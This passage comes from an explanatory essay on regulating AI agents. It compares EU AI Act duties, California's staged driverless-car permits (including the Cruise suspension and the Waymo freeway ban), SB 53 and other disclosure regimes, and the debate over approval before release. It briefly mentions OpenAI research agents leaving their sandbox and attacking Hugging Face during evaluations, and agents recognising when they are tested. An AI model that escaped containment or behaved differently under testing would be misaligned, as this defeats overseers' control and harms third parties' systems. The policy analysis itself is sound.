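The EU's AI Act has similar rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. It does not list refund decisions as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so no outsider has to agree to the release.

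A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. The provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs are used in later learning. For example, a hiring agent trained on its own past rejections as if they were correct could grow more biased.

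Under these rules, an unplanned change of model in a hiring agent could require a new assessment, while weekly memory updates might not. None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

China goes further for general-purpose AI by requiring security assessments for certain generative AI services, as an opinion article in the Observer notes. But Chinese regulators focus heavily on content and social stability, so a service that passes is not necessarily reliable.

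### Permission by stages

California's rules for self-driving vehicles resemble the staged release described earlier, except that a regulator decides when a company may advance. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the latest version in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new rules open the system to heavy trucks and require more evidence from all companies.

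| Permit | What it allows | Test miles to complete at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | The system drives while a safety driver watches | 50,000 for cars, 500,000 for heavy trucks |
| Driverless testing | The vehicle drives with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 for cars, 500,000 for heavy trucks |
| Deployment | The company serves the public | 25,000 more for cars, or 250,000 for heavy trucks, to widen the operating limits |

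The test miles must cover the conditions in which the company wants to operate. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a truck company may drive up to 400,000 of the miles for each testing stage in other states, but must drive at least 100,000 in California.

These minimums screen out only very bad vehicles. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the zero-failure bound on its crash rate is about 60 per million miles, over 30 times the human rate of 1.9 in the RAND report. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have a 39% chance of completing the distance without a crash.

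The California DMV therefore bases its decision mostly on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The safety case must cover hardware and software faults, situations that the design handles badly, cybersecurity, daily operations and risks specific to AI. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies must describe how their evidence supports the argument but need not submit all the evidence, because the files may be large and highly technical. The department can ask for more and consult outside experts.

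The department also has wide discretion. It grants a deployment permit only if the company's testing satisfies it that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Critics could fairly call this vague, and a strict numerical limit would be clearer, but test miles alone couldn't show that a company met it.

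A company must have its permit modified before it changes any of seven things, such as the level of automation or the days of operation. Covington notes that each modification requires new test miles and a new safety case, so companies have to allow for the regulator's timetable when they plan changes. But the rules push companies to update cars that customers own, because the manufacturer must keep the driving system off public roads until the owners have installed the available updates.

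Permit requirements also cover a company's own tests. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) bans autonomous driving on public roads except as the rules allow, even if no customer is on board. Developers of AI agents face no equivalent rule. For example, OpenAI needed no permit for the evaluations in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

A rule for agents, similar to a road permit for cars, could require developers to get permission before connecting an agent to other people's systems. That rule alone wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't intend those agents to leave their sandbox. A regulator would also need rules on how securely developers have to contain their tests.

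Days before Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the truck rules repealed, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Kodiak's permit, issued on 13 August, is for the first stage of testing and requires a safety driver behind the wheel, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California*.

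### Suspending Cruise and restricting Waymo

In early October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to The Drive's *California suspends Cruise robotaxi operations over risk to public safety*.

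Cruise met the California DMV on 3 October. In its suspension order, the DMV states that Cruise failed to disclose the pullover at that meeting, which hindered the department's evaluation of the cars' safety. The Drive reports that the department obtained the rest of the video only after another government agency told it the car had moved again.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The suspension took effect immediately and had no set end date, according to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* notes that Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned the company to the first stage but did not shut it down.

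The stages let the DMV respond proportionately, but the DMV depended on Cruise to describe the crash accurately. The permits stayed in force for three weeks after the meeting, long enough for the refund agent to decide 210,000 requests.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its report to the federal road safety agency. Courthouse News reports that Cruise staff tried to show the agency a recording on a video call, but the part with the dragging didn't play. They sent the full video the same day but didn't correct their account. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

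Another problem was that two state agencies oversaw the same taxis. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make companies meet safety requirements before letting them expand. The 2026 rules did not change the commission's separate requirements.

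The DMV used its powers more selectively on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways but let them keep operating on ordinary streets. Three Waymo taxis had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

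Waymo had already tried to fix the problem after similar incidents in the spring, pausing freeway rides in four cities and recalling nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after those corrections and despite an earlier restriction. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

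Waymo's strong crash record gave little warning of the construction incidents, because the human benchmark it uses excludes freeways and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. Waymo emphasises that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV considered the danger to construction workers enough to call the cars an "imminent hazard". The DMV was right not to wait for an injury, because three cars making the same mistake at one closure suggests a fault shared by the whole fleet.

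To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A mileage target would be a poor test of this. If a car met an active closure once every 500 freeway miles, it would meet only 50 in 25,000 miles. Even if it drove into none of them, its true failure rate could still be about 6%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without a failure, though Waymo could stage many of them on a private road.

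### Evidence from use

California's DMV has also dropped the disengagement reports that supplied the counts compared earlier. The reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and, in the DMV's view, gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report a takeover during testing only if a malfunction or degradation prevented the system from driving reliably.

The new measure should give a better count of real failures, but the company is the first to judge whether a malfunction caused each takeover, and it has a reason to call a takeover precautionary.

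Police provide a partial check on driverless cars. Since July 2026, an officer who sees one break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours. Officers may notice failures that the manufacturer's own monitoring misses.

Companies must also report hard braking, collisions, stranded vehicles and miles driven, which lets the state compare crash rates as well as counts. Waymo has by far the largest fleet of robotaxis. In 2026, its cars were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes on the state's dashboard for autonomous vehicles by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

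Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, providers will need a post-market monitoring plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life. They will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of cases to check, so a provider could have a monitoring plan and still have too few audited decisions to support any useful claim about the system's failure rate.

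### Disclosure rules for general-purpose models

California regulates general-purpose AI differently from cars. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

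SB 53 also requires developers to address the risks of internal deployment in their frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. But no official can stop or delay a release. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

The law leaves safety practices to the companies because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design but see gaps in it. They want California to build up independent evaluation, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development.

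New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It relies on disclosure too, so developers won't need the state's approval to release a model.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. Developers that sign the code agree to report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They don't have to wait for approval to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the EU market. Signatories also assess risks during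 development, but a model that a company uses only internally will often fall outside the Act.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release by agreement with developers. Britain's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra this way, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has similar arrangements. These institutes may find problems the developer missed, but the developer decides how much access to give them and whether to delay the release.

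| System of oversight | Can an outsider stop or delay a release? | Is internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards | Only in part |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, through disclosure |
| Testing by the UK and US institutes | No | Only if the developer gives access |
| California's vehicle permits | Yes | Yes, for any test on public roads |

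The last row shows that California will require permission when it thinks the danger justifies it. A general-purpose agent that handles refunds, writes code and searches the web is harder to fit into such a system, because nobody can list its operating conditions the way a company can list roads and weather.

### Supervised trials and official guidance

Some regulators take a middle course between full approval and disclosure by supervising trials on real cases. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, test them in real conditions before release. A national authority has to approve the plan, though in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Tests may last up to six months and can be extended by another six. In most cases the people affected must give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse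 or disregard the system's decisions.

An agent that decided 100 job applications a day for six months would handle about 18,000. If auditors found no errors, that would be enough to support an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 6,000. But applicants who consent may differ from those who refuse. Decisions must also be reversible, which rules out some work altogether, such as tasks where the agent could disclose someone's address.

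Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a scheme called AI Live Testing. Selected financial firms try AI services in real markets while the regulator's staff offer support and learn how the services behave. Firms remain responsible under the existing rules. The scheme gives the regulator early evidence about actual use, but joining is voluntary, and the firms that apply may be more careful than the rest.

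Singapore's government published guidance specifically on AI agents in January 2026. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which has no legal force of its own, advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, make named people accountable for it, test it before use and release it gradually.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a scientific report from a meeting in Singapore. Their ten principles for managing agents' risks include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), validated deployment and the ability to interrupt an agent. They caution that practice is much less mature for some principles than for others, especially where several agents work together. They also note that responsibility is spread among developers, the companies that use agents, cloud providers and open-source projects.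 A permit held by one company would therefore leave others responsible for some of the risk.

### The dispute over approval before release

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an FDA-style safety review before wide release. Two years later, Altman told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

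The Observer article argues for independent testing because the market rewards whoever releases first, so a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its model is safe enough. It compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which can experiment freely but can't sell a new compound until it has passed safety tests. Either a regulator or an independent body set up by the industry could test the models.

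Opponents reply that regulators don't yet know what to test. Drug regulators can require trials that measure a drug's effect on a defined disease, but no equivalent exists for an agent that does many kinds of work and may recognise when it is being tested. Ziosi and colleagues say regulators face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see disclosure as a way to gather the evidence needed for better rules.

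California's experience with driverless cars weakens that objection. The DMV has no test that proves a car safe, and its mileage minimums establish very little. Its most useful power has been to narrow a permit when evidence of danger appears, as it did with Waymo. A licence for AI agents could work the same way if the regulator learned about failures quickly and didn't rely on the company's own account, as the DMV did in the Cruise case.

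Cost is a better argument against requiring approval for every agent. A fixed cost of $1 million for tests and paperwork would barely affect OpenAI but would put many start-ups out of business, and the Observer warns about rules that only large companies can afford. A regulator could exempt agents that can do only limited damage. The retailer loses at most $50 if the refund agent makes a wrongful payment, and it already has a strong incentive to prevent this, so outside approval would add little.

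Liability deals with harm to others without requiring a regulator to design a test. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should hold developers strictly liable for some harms, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for the dangers itself.

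The weakness of this approach, as Weil recognises, is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Society should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year to remove that risk. A developer with $10 billion in assets can lose only a tenth of the damage, so it has a reason to spend at most $10 million a year. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse, so that the developer pays for the risk before a disaster. Courts would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred, which is the same measurement problem regulators face.

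Approval at public release would also come too late for some dangers. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that safeguards must also cover risky non-public uses of advanced models. The Observer's proposal does not restrict development, so it would not have covered the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 covers internal use but only requires developers to describe the risks. A mandatory wait before internal deployment, like the one Anna Wang proposes, would give outsiders time to examine a model, but it could stop a dangerous one only if someone also had the authority to extend the wait.
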